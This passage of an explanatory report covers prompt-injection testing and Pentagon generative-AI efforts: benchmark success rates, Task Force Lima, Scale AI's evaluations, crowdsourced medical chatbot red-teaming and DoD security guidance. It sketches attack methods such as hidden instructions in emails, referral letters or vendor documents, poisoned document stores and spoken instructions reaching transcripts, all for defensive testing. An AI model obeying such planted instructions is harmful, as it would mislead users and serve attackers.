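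The competition's attackers could also see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause. A real outsider would seldom know that much. But the competition's attackers had only one turn with the agent, so they could not build up an attack over several. Dziemian and colleagues treat their attack success rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks and caution against reading them as measures of security in real use.

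### Testing a defense against attackers who know it

Developers often add a filter or extra training and then show that the old attacks no longer work. This repeats the mistake of relying on AgentDojo's original attacks, since attackers can study the new defense first. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) presents attacks written to get around particular published defenses. Dziemian and colleagues cite it as evidence that adaptive attacks can easily bypass defenses with reported attack success rates of 0 percent.

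The project included a competition for human attackers on AgentDojo tasks, with 10 models and 5 defenses. The organizers paid $200 for the shortest successful attack on each challenge. A human attack counted only if the agent also finished the user's own task, so the user would have had less reason to suspect anything. The automated attacks only had to complete the attacker's task, so their success rates are not directly comparable with the human ones, even though both came from the same environment.

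A fair test of a defense gives the testers a description of it, time to experiment and some feedback on what fails. The developers should not change the defense during the test. An attack success rate of zero is hard to interpret without a record of how much time and access the testers had. Lists of forbidden phrases do especially badly against such testers because, as David C points out, there are endless ways to reword an attack.

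### Results for models released in 2026

Models have become much harder to hijack. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra withstood 99.79 percent of indirect attacks from GPT-Red, the company's automated attacker, compared with 96.23 percent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has dropped two of its older prompt injection tests because recent models pass them almost every time.

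A failure rate of 0.21 percent would still give an attacker about a 19 percent chance of success over 100 independent attempts, and 88 percent over 1,000. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* also warns that such percentages are shares of test attacks, not the probability of a breach in use. OpenAI trained Astra with GPT-Red as well, so this score partly measures how well the model handles a type of attacker it was trained against.

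Attacks from outsiders are a harder test. Gray Swan has collected successful attacks from its 2026 competitions into a benchmark, and OpenAI and Anthropic both publish their results on it. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* gives the figures for Anthropic's models.

| Model | Chance of at least one success within 15 attempts | Published by |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% | OpenAI |
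| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | Anthropic |

Comparing results within one company is safer than comparing them between the two, since the companies may have used different versions of the benchmark or different safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, also from September, calls Mythos 5.1 the company's most robust model so far on the external benchmark for indirect injection.

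The results for GPT-6 Astra come from attacks that people wrote against other models months before its release. They are comparable to the 11 percent in CAISI's test, and the benchmark has no result comparable to the 81 percent. PromptArmor's newer benchmark, *FrontierBreach*, generates attacks from real incidents and places them in long office tasks, such as analyzing a bond portfolio. PromptArmor reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, and says it knows of no other benchmark that has succeeded against that model. The company sells AI security and has an interest in finding weaknesses, but its result is what one would expect from CAISI's experience.

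Opus 5 also let no attack through in 129 browser scenarios. By the rule for clean tests, up to about 2.3 percent of similar scenarios could still be vulnerable, if the 129 are a fair sample. The scenarios didn't test agents outside a browser. VentureBeat reports that an attack on Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but that through a graphical interface the success rate reached 57.1 percent by the 200th attempt, even with safeguards. A defense team therefore cannot apply a score published by a model's maker to a different application.

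### Whether prompt injection can be eliminated

The NCSC's doubts come from the lack of a boundary between instructions and data, and no test score can settle them. David C argues that developers do not create that boundary by detecting injections, training models to favor the real instructions or marking which text is data. Developers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and thinks some risk will always remain. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder.

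The NCSC's argument is about whether developers can ever guarantee that no attack will work. The falling success rates are the best evidence against its view, but they only show that attacks work less often. Testing cannot provide a guarantee, because even if every attack in a test fails, that only lowers the estimated upper limit on the success rate. A stronger objection is that the argument applies to current models, and designs such as ASIDE, which separate instructions from data inside the model, could eventually weaken it.

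Many security specialists reply that a system can be safe enough even if its model is not. David C agrees and recommends controls outside the model that behave the same way every time. One rule is that a model should have no more privileges than the party whose text it is reading. An assistant reading a stranger's email then could not use any tool the stranger should not control. Dziemian and colleagues also call for designs that keep untrusted text from steering an agent's actions. A NIST request for information in the Federal Register (2026) mentions organizations that already apply least privilege, which means giving a system only the access its task requires.

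These limits make agents less useful, since people often want an assistant to read a message from outside and then act on it. The limits also do little to prevent false answers. In the Copilot attack, the assistant only had to display the wrong bank details, and the employee would have made the payment.

### Setting a pass mark

If some injections will always succeed, a pass mark of zero successes mainly encourages weak tests, because a team could meet it by making fewer attempts or using older attacks. It is better to base the pass mark on the harm a successful attack would cause. The system's owner estimates how many attempts an adversary could make before someone noticed, then decides what chance of success would be tolerable across that many attempts.

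If the owner will accept a 5 percent chance of any success in 100 independent attempts, the success rate per attempt has to be about 0.05 percent or lower. To show this at 95 percent confidence, the team would need about 5,840 independent attempts with no successes. Few teams could write that many different attacks, so for a tool that can do serious damage, a low measured rate will rarely be enough by itself. David C concludes that a language model may be the wrong choice for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk. In the Defense Department, the authorizing official would have to make that judgment before granting an authority to operate.

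Where the design is supposed to limit the harm, the team can assume that the attacker already controls the model, skip the injection, and send the forbidden tool calls itself. A pass mark of zero successful attacks makes sense here, because a fixed rule should block the same call every time and any success is a fault that the developers can find and fix. The team still has to try every route to the tool, including any that go through another application.

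Many systems will need both kinds of pass mark. For example, an assistant might search maintenance manuals and send email, but only to addresses inside the organization. No test call should get a message to an outside address, whatever the model does. But the assistant has to be able to give advice, so a planted document could still lead it to give false repair advice. The team needs to agree on a limit for this before the test, measure how often it happens, and record how hard the testers tried.

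## Task Force Lima: what the Pentagon's generative AI task force tested and recommended

The Defense Department created Task Force Lima on August 10, 2023, to work out how it should use generative AI. This was eleven weeks before MITRE gave prompt injection an ID in ATLAS. The task force spent 16 months collecting proposed uses and writing recommendations, and closed in December 2024. During that time its commander said that red teams were testing models for vulnerabilities, but the task force's published findings include no attack results.

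### A mandate to advise

Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy secretary of defense, established the task force in a Department of Defense memo, *Establishment of Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023). She directed it to "develop, evaluate, recommend, and monitor" generative AI across the department. CDAO chaired the task force through its Algorithmic Warfare Directorate, and Navy Captain M. Xavier Lugo, a member of that directorate, became the task force's commander. According to CDAO (2023), the other members came from the military services, the Joint Staff, the intelligence community and elsewhere in the department, with outside experts from industry and universities.

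Hicks gave the task force five objectives: speed up promising projects, connect scattered research efforts, educate the workforce, coordinate with outside partners, and evaluate solutions across areas such as doctrine, training, personnel and policy. Hicks also wanted it to identify protective measures, but did not mention red-teaming in the memo.

The task force could recommend a policy, but other bodies had to adopt it. The department's chief information officer remained responsible for cybersecurity, and nothing in the memo lets the task force require a security test or block an authority to operate. Hicks attached a charter and a governance plan to the memo, which is marked "Unclassified When Separated from Attachments," implying that at least one attachment was restricted. Any more specific duty to test would probably be in those attachments.

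### The proposed uses

The task force asked people across the department and the federal government to propose applications, and by February 2024 it had more than 180 proposals. At CDAO's data and AI symposium that month, Lugo said about 60 percent of them asked only for a chatbot, according to Nextgov's *DOD's generative AI task force looks for 'blind spots'* (2024). Many of the rest would automate routine work.

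Lugo had said in September 2023 that the task force was concentrating on low-risk mission areas, according to GovConWire's *A Look Into Task Force Lima, the DOD's Dedicated Generative AI Team*. Applications with routine purposes can still be attacked. A tool that summarizes email, for example, reads text from strangers, which is how Zenity reached Copilot.

Email summaries were also Lugo's example of a blind spot. A summary is useful until it leaves out the one message telling someone to attend a meeting with the boss. Lugo was describing an ordinary mistake, but an attacker can cause the same failure on purpose. In Gray Swan's 2026 competition, a planted message made an assistant leave an urgent email about a contract deadline out of its summary. A tester can measure the ordinary mistake by giving the assistant a normal inbox and counting the important messages it omits, then measure the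 attack by adding a hostile message to the same inbox and counting again. Good performance on the normal inbox is very weak evidence that the assistant will withstand the attack.

According to Nextgov, Lugo also wanted to see how the technology could work in the background without people knowing it was there. That would make such an attack harder to catch, because someone who doesn't know a model has filtered their mail has no reason to look for a missing message.

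### The sandbox

At the symposium, Lugo promised a sandbox within 30 days where the defense community could try out different AI tools. GovCIO Media's *Pentagon Generative AI Task Force Releasing New Exploration Tool Soon* reports that the sandbox would also collect measurements, and that Lugo hoped to add CDAO's testing and assurance tools to it. Lugo argued that people had to use the technology to learn its limits, but shouldn't use it for tasks it wasn't ready for.

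A shared sandbox would have suited red-teaming well because several teams could have tried the same attacks on the same models without risk to a working system. CDAO's summary of findings, published ten months later, recommends building experimental environments, but it contains no measurements from this sandbox and does not show whether the testing tools were ever added to it.

### The public evidence of red-teaming

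The clearest evidence that red-teaming took place is secondhand. According to a Washington Times (2024) story about the task force's closure, its commander, Lugo, said earlier that year that the department had charged "red teams" with testing AI models for vulnerabilities. The story does not name the teams or models or describe the attacks. Lugo may have made the remark at the February symposium, which the story mentions next, but Nextgov and GovCIO Media do not include it in their accounts of that event.

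The remark is also about models, while most of the attacks in ATLAS's case studies depended on the application around the model. A red team that tested only the models would have missed much of what went wrong with MathGPT and Copilot. The remark is therefore evidence that somebody had the job of looking for weaknesses, but not that anyone attacked the proposed applications.

*Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities* (2024), a slide deck by CDAO's own testers from the same month, divides testing into four kinds: the model alone, the model within a larger system, the whole capability on realistic missions against realistic adversaries, and its effect on the people who use it. Security belongs to the second kind, and a full red-team exercise would fit the third.

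The tools lagged behind this plan. JATIC, CDAO's program for shared testing software, covered only the first kind, the model alone, and initially focused on image classification and object detection. Two of the 11 tools in the deck are for deliberate attacks: IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a library of attacks and defenses, and Armory, a testbed for running such attacks at scale. Given JATIC's initial focus, they could help a tester with evasion (AML.T0015) but not with checking whether an assistant obeys an instruction in an email. In early 2024, the department's shared tools were thus at roughly the same stage as the ATLAS catalog had been in 2020.

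CDAO acknowledged some of these gaps, listing testers' lack of AI expertise and the shortage of tools for testing under realistic conditions among its main problems. It had also learned that evaluating the person and the system as a unit was even more important with generative AI. This applies to testing attacks as well, since the Copilot fraud depended on an employee trusting the answer.

### The Scale AI contract

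On February 20, 2024, the data-labeling and testing company Scale AI announced a one-year contract with CDAO to develop ways of testing language models. Demarest (2024) noted in *Scale AI to evaluate large language models for Pentagon* that the announcement gave no dollar value. Scale AI said it would write benchmark tests for the department's own uses and add them to its testing platform.

DefenseScoop's *Scale AI to set the Pentagon's path for testing and evaluating large* (2024) explains the method. With an image classifier, testers hold back some labeled pictures and count how many the model gets wrong. A language model is harder to grade because several different answers may be acceptable, and a small change of wording can alter the meaning. The plan therefore relied on people from the department:

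1. Department staff help to write pairs of prompts and responses, and layers of reviewers check that each response is as good as one from a human in the military.
2. Scale keeps these pairs as a holdout dataset, on subjects such as world knowledge and truthfulness.
3. Testers run existing models on the prompts and evaluate their answers against the dataset.
4. They record the results in model cards, short documents on how well a model performs and what it is best used for.
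5. As much of this as possible becomes automatic, so that officials have a baseline for each new model.

Later, a model in use would also alert officials when it strayed from the subjects on which it had been tested.

This plan would measure whether a model gives good answers. In its statement, Scale promised more robust and resilient AI in classified environments, but neither DefenseScoop nor Demarest reports any plan to attack the models. A benchmark of ordinary questions can easily miss a weakness that appears only under attack, as the ToxiGen benchmark missed the edit to PoisonGPT.

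Testers could still have reused the benchmark to test attacks. Suppose an assistant correctly answers 180 of 200 questions about after-action reports. The testers then add a false document to its store for each question and ask again, and it gets 120 right. The team could report the drop of 60 correct answers under AML.T0070 as a measure of retrieval poisoning. The main expense in such a test is getting military reviewers to agree on a set of answers, and Scale's contract would have paid for that.

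DefenseScoop reported that Scale was also working with Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The department might want to buy these companies' models, which is a reason for CDAO to have someone other than Scale repeat the most important tests.

### The guardrails memo and the toolkit

The department issued interim guidance on generative AI in 2023 and later a "Guidelines & Guardrails" memorandum on governing it. On December 11, 2024, CDAO released a toolkit to help project leaders apply the memorandum. CDAO's *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024) says that the toolkit shares much of its content with the Responsible AI Toolkit of November 2023. The new toolkit covers each stage of a project's development and adds 33 tools for risks specific to generative AI.

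One addition is a guide that helps users decide whether to use generative AI at all. This could prevent more attacks than many filters. If an ordinary search would answer the question, leaving out the language model also removes the risk of prompt injection.

CDAO's announcement does not list the 33 tools, so it does not show whether any of them supports red-teaming or refers to ATLAS. Project leaders use the toolkit to assess their own projects, and they are poorly placed to judge whether a determined attacker could get past their safeguards.

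None of the other public documents names ATLAS or gives an attack success rate. These are the founding memo, the testing slides, the press accounts of Lugo's talk and of the Scale contract, and the task force's summary of its findings. The red teams may still have used ATLAS in internal reports.

### Obstacles and recommendations in the executive summary

The department published only an executive summary of the task force's final report. CDAO's *Task Force Lima Executive Summary* names four technical problems that limit where generative AI can be used: hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), lack of explainability, security vulnerabilities, and limited testing techniques. Without good tests, officials can't tell how serious a vulnerability is or whether a repair has worked. The summary does not identify the vulnerabilities, so they could be prompt injections, data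 leaks, or ordinary software flaws.

CDAO wanted the department to keep running pilots and to embed test and evaluation teams in them. An embedded team can attack the real application, with its actual documents, users and tools, while the developers can still change the design. But testers who work beside the developers every day may come to share their assumptions, so a pilot would also benefit from a second team that arrives late and has no part in building the system.

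CDAO found that the department's older processes for authorizing systems to operate can't keep up with the changing security problems of generative AI. It recommended provisional authorizations for language model services on the main commercial clouds, and policies that would let one part of the department accept an authorization granted by another. It also wanted to maintain a dashboard of platforms that have an authority to operate or an interim authorization to test, which is temporary permission to run a system for testing.

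Sharing authorizations would avoid a lot of repeated work, such as on hosting, encryption and user accounts. Attack results are harder to share. If one command finds a low attack success rate for a chatbot with no tools, another command can infer almost nothing from it about the same model connected to email. The dashboard could help commands avoid misapplying results if each entry listed the tested application's documents and tools, the attacks tried, and the version of ATLAS used.

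CDAO also suggested using generative AI to make the authorization process more efficient, which could create a new target. If a model helps review a vendor's security documents, the vendor has a strong interest in the result and could hide an instruction in one of them. This would be an indirect prompt injection (AML.T0051.001). The department would have to red-team the reviewing tool before relying on it.

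### NIPRGPT and CamoGPT

The summary names two pilots, NIPRGPT and CamoGPT. The first was an experimental Air Force chatbot named after NIPRNet, the department's unclassified network, and the second was a similar Army project. CDAO recommended expanding such platforms quickly so that employees would have an alternative to commercial chatbots, where they might enter information that should not leave the department. It also called for research on classification by aggregation, where pieces of unclassified information become classified when combined.

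Hosting a chatbot on a defense network keeps what employees type from going to an outside company's public service. But it does not prevent prompt injection, since a user can still paste in a hostile document. A successful attack could even do more harm if people give the chatbot more sensitive files because the hosting is safer. The summary does not mention any attack tests of either pilot.

It does describe the practical difficulties of pilots in general. Many depended on unusually knowledgeable leaders who could work with commercial developers, and even the most advanced were short of computing power. These are poor conditions for security testing, because a thorough red-team exercise needs expert staff and many runs of the model. The department has since moved from pilots to GenAI.mil, a service for its whole workforce.

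### Who took over the work

CDAO recommended closing the task force and distributing its work among the offices responsible for it. The summary lists eight tasks, all led by CDAO with support from other offices.

| Task | Supporting offices |
|---|---|
| Experimental environments and exercises for pilots | Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which brings in commercial technology; combatant commands |
| New generative AI and new ways of testing it | Director of Operational Test and Evaluation |
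| Security standards developed with other agencies | Chief information officer; offices for acquisition, policy and intelligence |
| Research on classification and security; expansion of platforms such as NIPRGPT and CamoGPT | Chief information officer; intelligence office |
| A strategy for buying and maintaining generative AI | DIU; chief information officer |
| Guidelines, guardrails and policies | Policy office |
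| Faster authorizations and the dashboard | Chief information officer |
| Information sharing and guidance on low-risk experiments | Military departments |

Most of the task force's duties went back to the office that had run it. The second row, the most important for red-teaming, gives the department's independent office for operational testing a supporting role. The list does not include red-teaming as a separate task, so no office clearly inherited the work that Lugo had mentioned.

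The pilots went to a new team, the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell, which CDAO manages with DIU. The department announced the Cell on December 11, 2024, the day it released the toolkit. The Washington Times reported initial funding of about $100 million for fiscal years 2024 and 2025. According to CDAO's *AI Rapid Capabilities Cell*, the Cell gives priority to pilots in the areas the task force identified. These include command and control, intelligence, weapons development and autonomous systems, as well as office work such as finance, personnel and legal analysis.

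That work carries much more risk than the low-risk areas of September 2023. A poisoned document in a planning system could influence where forces or supplies go, while a wrong answer from a chatbot about leave policy is a nuisance. The Cell was also to invest in shared infrastructure for experiments and testing, although CDAO did not mention red-teaming in its description.

### How much the task force settled

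Task Force Lima arguably did useful groundwork. In 2023 the department had many separate experiments and no common view of them. The task force found out what people wanted, identified shortages of staff and computing power, and gave its successor a list of areas for pilots. It openly acknowledged that the tests were inadequate and sensibly proposed putting testers into pilots. Hicks had asked for recommendations, so it would be unfair to judge the task force as a testing laboratory.

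On a more critical reading, the task force coordinated other people's work and left the hardest problem unsolved. Defense One's *The Pentagon's generative-AI task force is trying to answer a lot of* (2024) reported in July 2024 that recommendations were reaching Radha Plumb, the head of CDAO. DiNardo (2024), in *Task Force Lima report on generative AI nears 'final stages'*, wrote that same month that the report was due in August. By late October it had still not appeared. DefenseScoop's *Questions on DOD's plans for generative AI swirl as Task Force Lima's* (2024) reported that Pentagon spokespeople had not granted the requests it had made since August to interview Lugo or another member, and had not directly answered questions about the final report. A spokesperson said CDAO was reviewing the findings in light of a new White House memorandum on AI and national security. The summary released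 in December still listed limited testing techniques as an obstacle.

The first reading is stronger on planning and coordination, but the public evidence favors the critics on red-teaming. The department has good reasons to keep working attacks secret, especially those against systems in use. It could still publish the type of attack, the number of attempts and the success rate without the attack text, much as CAISI did a month after the task force closed. Without such figures, an outside security team can learn from Task Force Lima which applications the department wanted, but not how well any of them resisted attack.

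Research on testing continued after the task force closed. In May 2025, Lanus, Chandrasekaran and colleagues presented work on how to test language models that the government might buy, in *Test and Evaluation of Large Language Models to Support Informed Government Acquisition*. The work was supported in part by the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, the office that the summary had named to help CDAO find better tests.

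## The crowdsourced red-teaming of military medical chatbots

While Task Force Lima was collecting proposals, CDAO also recruited people to look for faults in language models. In early 2024 it offered prize money for examples of bias. Later that year it had military clinicians and health care analysts test chatbots for medical use, and they reported more than 800 findings. This is one of the few figures the Defense Department has published from tests of language models, but it is hard to interpret because the department has not published how many conversations produced the findings.

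### The bias bounty

In 2016, the department began running bug bounties, which pay outside researchers to report flaws in software. Nextgov's *Pentagon’s new bug bounty seeks to find bias in AI systems* (2024) reports that CDAO ran one on language models from January 29 to February 27, 2024, with a prize fund of $24,000. Two companies, ConductorAI and Bugcrowd, scored the entries using a legal definition of bias, which requires a model's output to disproportionately affect a federally protected class. CDAO planned a second bounty with BiasBounty.AI, according to MeriTalk (2024).

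The contest's winner, writing as securingdev in *Hacking AI Bias while Hacking Human Bias*, gives the fullest account of the task. Researchers gave an open-source model jobs that the department might give it, using a chat window, and pressed a button to report biased answers. The first 35 researchers with five valid findings qualified for the prize round, where most of the money went to the top three.

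The winner submitted 150 findings. The model discriminated against pregnant women, assumed superior officers were men, and favored companies whose chief executives were men with English names. When selecting candidates for medical research, it tended to choose young men, even though the prompt called for a diverse group.

These findings were hard to judge because, according to securingdev, the organizers had no taxonomy for scoring them and no clear guidelines on what counted as biased. Reviewers rejected some early findings because the model had hedged with words such as "may" or "likely," and the organizers changed some of the rules before the prize round. A total count of findings from this contest would therefore partly reflect the judges' changing standards, though CDAO does not appear to have published one.

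The winner responded by testing more systematically, changing one factor at a time and recording repeated runs. In one test, the model chose the same three people out of five ten times in a row. There are ten ways to choose three people from five, so the chance that nine further random choices all match the first is (1/10)⁹, or one in a billion, far lower than the winner's estimate of less than 0.06 percent. Still, a model may repeat an answer for reasons unrelated to bias, such as the order of the names. A stronger test would change only the protected trait, for example by swapping two candidates' genders, and check whether the choice changes.

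### The medical pilot

The department announced the results of the medical exercise on January 2, 2025, in a release that OrangeSlices AI's *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine* reprints. Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that organizes public evaluations of AI, conducted the exercise with the Defense Health Agency and the office that buys the military's health record systems, as part of CDAO's Crowdsourced AI Red-Teaming Assurance Program. Military Health System's *2024 Lays the Foundation for Using Artificial Intelligence in Military Medicine* (2025) dates the exercise to the fall of 2024.

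More than 200 clinicians and analysts compared three popular language models in two possible uses: summarizing clinical notes so that a doctor can grasp a patient's history quickly, and giving medical advice as a chatbot.

Defense officials described the method in DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes ‘biases that could impact the military’s healthcare’* (2025). The organizers instructed volunteers from the military health system to simulate realistic situations, such as summarizing a patient's record or asking for clinical advice, using fictional cases instead of real patient data. They masked the models' identities to prevent bias, and the department has not named the models since. Reviewers inside and outside the department checked the plan beforehand.

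Humane Intelligence does not appear to have published its own account. In their descriptions, the officials did not say what counted as a finding, who judged the reports, or whether the organizers removed duplicates. They also did not say how long people tested or how the testers divided their time among the models. The only kind of finding they described was bias, "such as bias related to demographics."

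The release refers to "findings of potential vulnerabilities and biases," but Lisbeth Perez wrote in MeriTalk that the pilot had identified more than 800 vulnerabilities. Without "potential," the number sounds like a count of confirmed faults. The department has not published how many of the reports the reviewers confirmed.

### Why 800 findings is not a failure rate

The department published the approximate number of findings but not the number of conversations, so the failure rate cannot be calculated. If each of 200 participants had 10 conversations, and no conversation produced more than one finding, 800 findings would mean that 40 percent of conversations went wrong. With 100 conversations each, the rate would be 4 percent.

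A count of harmful answers can even rank models in the wrong order. *Red Teaming Large Language Models for Healthcare* (Balazadeh, Cooper et al., 2025) describes a similar but smaller exercise at a conference in August 2024. In about two hours, 46 participants found 32 prompts that drew potentially harmful answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o accounted for 18 of these, more than any other model, because participants preferred to use it. The organizers later ran the prompts on all the models, and GPT-4o did best on prompts that had come from a different model's failures. It failed on 4 of the 14 they tried, or 29 percent, while the other models failed on 52 to 73 percent of theirs.

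Even the number of conversations would not be enough, because people report some answers that are acceptable and overlook others that are harmful. Suppose F is the number of reports, v the share of them that are valid, d the share of real failures that testers notice, and N the number of conversations. If each conversation has at most one failure and nobody reports the same one twice, then

failure rate = (F × v) / (N × d).

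With 800 reports in 10,000 conversations, the simple rate is 8 percent. If 75 percent of the reports are valid, testers reported 600 failures. If they noticed only 60 percent of all failures (d = 0.6), the total is 1,000 and the rate is 10 percent. d matters most for summaries, since a tester has to compare a summary with the whole record to notice that it omits an allergy. Organizers could estimate d by planting known errors in some of the summaries and counting how many the testers report.

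To compute useful rates, the department would need:

- a log of every conversation, including those in which nothing went wrong
- a written definition of a finding, with grades for severity
- reviewers who judge the reports independently and combine duplicates
- separate totals for each model and each use
- a record of how testers chose their questions.

*Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior* (2025) describes an exercise with 80 participants and 376 different prompts. It reports that 143 of those prompts (38 percent) drew an inappropriate response from at least one model. But the participants were trying to find bad answers, so a patient with an ordinary question would not necessarily face the same risk.

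Estimating that risk requires a sample of typical cases. In an assessment cited in the same study, clinicians reviewed GPT-4's answers to simulated messages from cancer patients and judged that 11 of 156, or 7.1 percent, could cause severe harm. More recently, *Google's health AI agent tops Gemini but carries safety gaps* (Diaz, 2026) reported that a Google health agent had safety gaps in 17 percent of its summaries. The systems cannot be ranked by these percentages, which measure different failures, but each is a share of the answers that reviewers examined.

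The instructions given to testers also affect the result. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) took instructions from five real exercises, varied the harm they named, and gave them to an automated attacker. Across 22,500 attacks on five models, instructions with examples of harm were associated with higher attack success rates, and those with explicit definitions of harm with lower ones. The attacker was a language model, so human testers may react differently. Feffer and colleagues call results published without their instructions "uninterpretable." That may be too strong for a single harmful answer that others can reproduce, but it is a fair objection to comparing the pilot's total with another exercise's.

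### Honest questions and deliberate attacks

The department calls the pilot red-teaming, but its participants simulated ordinary work. Balazadeh and colleagues made the same choice explicitly, telling participants to assume that users mean well. Participants in both exercises searched hard for failures, but the failures they found could happen to a doctor without an adversary.

ATLAS lists methods of attack, so the table sorts the published findings by whether the failure requires an attacker in real use. It also adds three attacks that a team could try on the same two applications.

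| Failure | Who reported it | ATLAS entry |
|---|---|---|
| The model treats people differently by gender or another protected trait | Bias bounty; officials describing the medical pilot mention demographic bias | None, if the question is honest |
| The model invents a patient's test score and bases its advice on it | Balazadeh and colleagues | None |
| The model gives the answer a user seems to want | Balazadeh and colleagues | None, unless the user is deliberately getting past a limit (AML.T0054) |
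| A hidden instruction in a referral letter changes the summary | No published finding from either CDAO exercise | AML.T0051.001, indirect prompt injection |
| A false guideline in the chatbot's document store changes its advice | No published finding from either CDAO exercise | AML.T0070, RAG Poisoning |
| A user extracts another patient's details | No published finding from either CDAO exercise | AML.T0057, LLM Data Leakage |

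ATLAS has entries for harm to users and financial harm, but they are for the consequences of an attack. Filing a biased answer there would wrongly imply that an adversary caused it. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) lists ATLAS and NIST's Generative AI Profile among the taxonomies that red-teamers use to sort findings. The NIST profile fits most of the pilot's likely findings better because it includes harmful bias and confabulation (NIST's term for hallucination) as risks whether or not there is an attack.

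Some of the 800 findings may have been successful attacks, since the release describes red-teaming as the use of "adversarial techniques." The department has not published a breakdown, so outsiders cannot tell how many, if any, would count toward an attack success rate.

An attacker might cause some of these failures on purpose, as with the email summaries that worried Lugo. If a chatbot tends to accept whatever diagnosis the question suggests, someone who can edit a patient's record may only need to add a misleading remark, not an instruction to the model. Security testers should read clinicians' findings for weaknesses like this.

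### Clinicians and security specialists as testers

People without medical training cannot recognize many medical errors. In one example from Balazadeh and colleagues, a participant told GPT-4o that it was a joint replacement surgeon, then described an older woman with knee pain and asked about her surgical options. GPT-4o recommended a total knee replacement. A security specialist would probably have passed this answer because it sounds reasonable, but the shooting pain down the back of the woman's leg probably came from sciatica, which a new knee would not help.

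Clinicians also know which questions their colleagues would ask, but few know how to hide an instruction in a document, imitate the markers that separate parts of a prompt, or check which records a chatbot can retrieve.

The winner of the bias bounty, by contrast, was a security researcher who controlled the variables and recorded the runs so that others could reproduce them. These habits would have helped the medical exercises too. When Balazadeh and colleagues repeated their prompts two to four months later, the original failure recurred in 27 of 37 attempts on the model where participants had first reported it. But the bounty's researchers and judges often disagreed about whether an answer was biased, and skill at testing did not settle that question.

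Neither CDAO exercise had clinicians and security specialists test the same system separately, so the published results cannot show which group finds more problems, though the two would probably find different ones. Balazadeh and colleagues put at least one clinical expert in each group alongside people with technical backgrounds. A defense team could use the same arrangement to test attacks. The security specialist would hide an instruction in a fictional patient's record, and two clinicians would compare the summaries made with and without it, not knowing which was which, and decide whether the difference could hurt the patient. The specialist can establish that the attack changed the text, but judging the harm takes a clinician, who would recognize that leaving out a blood thinner is more dangerous than leaving out an old ankle sprain.

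The same test could measure whether clinicians notice the attack. If they catch the missing drug when they read the manipulated summary during a busy simulated shift, the attack has failed in practice even though it changed the model's output.

### The promised benchmark datasets

The department said the pilot would lead to benchmark datasets for evaluating future vendors and tools. A spokesperson told DefenseScoop that CDAO was also writing a playbook to help other parts of the department run their own exercises. As of early December 2026, neither the datasets nor the playbook appears to be public.

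There are signs of work inside the department. DVIDS's *MHSRS 2025* (2025), a photo caption from the military's media service, records an August 4, 2025, talk on red-teaming generative AI for military medicine by Jesus Caban, the Defense Health Agency's chief data and analytics officer. The talk presumably covered this pilot. But in November 2025, *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) still described the study with more than 800 findings as "yet-unpublished." In May 2026, the body of CDAO's *AI Assurance* web page read only "Coming Soon."

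Other work does not fill the gap. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* argues that the department lacks standardized, enforceable AI safety benchmarks and should keep a central collection of them under CDAO. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a later military benchmark for language models, covers the laws of armed conflict, not medicine.

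If the questions were public, a vendor could train a model on them and score well without making the model safer. The department could still publish its grading method, each model's failure rate, and a few sample questions it no longer uses.

If the department built its datasets only from the 800 findings, they would contain questions that three models failed in 2024. Newer models may pass most of those questions and fail others, so a benchmark also needs ordinary cases and regular additions.

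According to the Military Health System, the Defense Health Agency conducted a limited release of a related tool, its Clinical AI Agent, between October 31 and December 11, 2025. The agent records and analyzes conversations. If such a tool writes notes from what it hears, a patient could speak an instruction that reaches the model through the transcript. A team could test this with actors and fictional cases, and record any successful attack under AML.T0051.001.

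## The 2025 cybersecurity guide for defense AI: from catalog entries to security controls

A tester can report a successful attack under its ATLAS number, but the authorizing official who reads the report has to decide whether the system has adequate security controls, such as access rules, filters and logs. Version 2 of the Defense Department's *Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide*, published in July 2025, links attacks to controls by matching threats to the phases of an AI system's life and listing controls for each phase (DoD, 2025). The guide draws heavily on ATLAS, but its threat tables do not name jailbreaks, retrieval poisoning or tool misuse. The tables list "Injection Attacks," but it is unclear whether DoD meant prompt injection.

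### From a threat to an authorization

The guide's method has five main steps:

1. The system's owner decides how much harm a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would cause.
2. The team looks up threats in Appendix B, which has tables for design and acquisition, development, deployment and use, and monitoring. DoD took most of these threats from ATLAS.
3. The team chooses controls from the list for that phase. They come from CNSSI 1253, which selects safeguards for national security systems from NIST's SP 800-53 catalog.
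4. The team assesses the model and the infrastructure that hosts it. The infrastructure needs an authority to operate. The model doesn't, but it goes through a separate review, and the results become part of the infrastructure's authorization package.
5. An assessor reviews the package, and the authorizing official decides whether to accept the remaining risk. If the team cannot fix a serious weakness before deployment, the official can refuse authorization or justify going ahead in a plan that tracks the weakness.

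The division in step 4 does not clearly assign some parts of a language model application to either review. DoD describes a model as an algorithm and a data set, and the infrastructure layer as computing power, storage, networks and managed services. Both reviews could leave out a system prompt, a document store or an email tool, so a team should state in the package who assessed each one.

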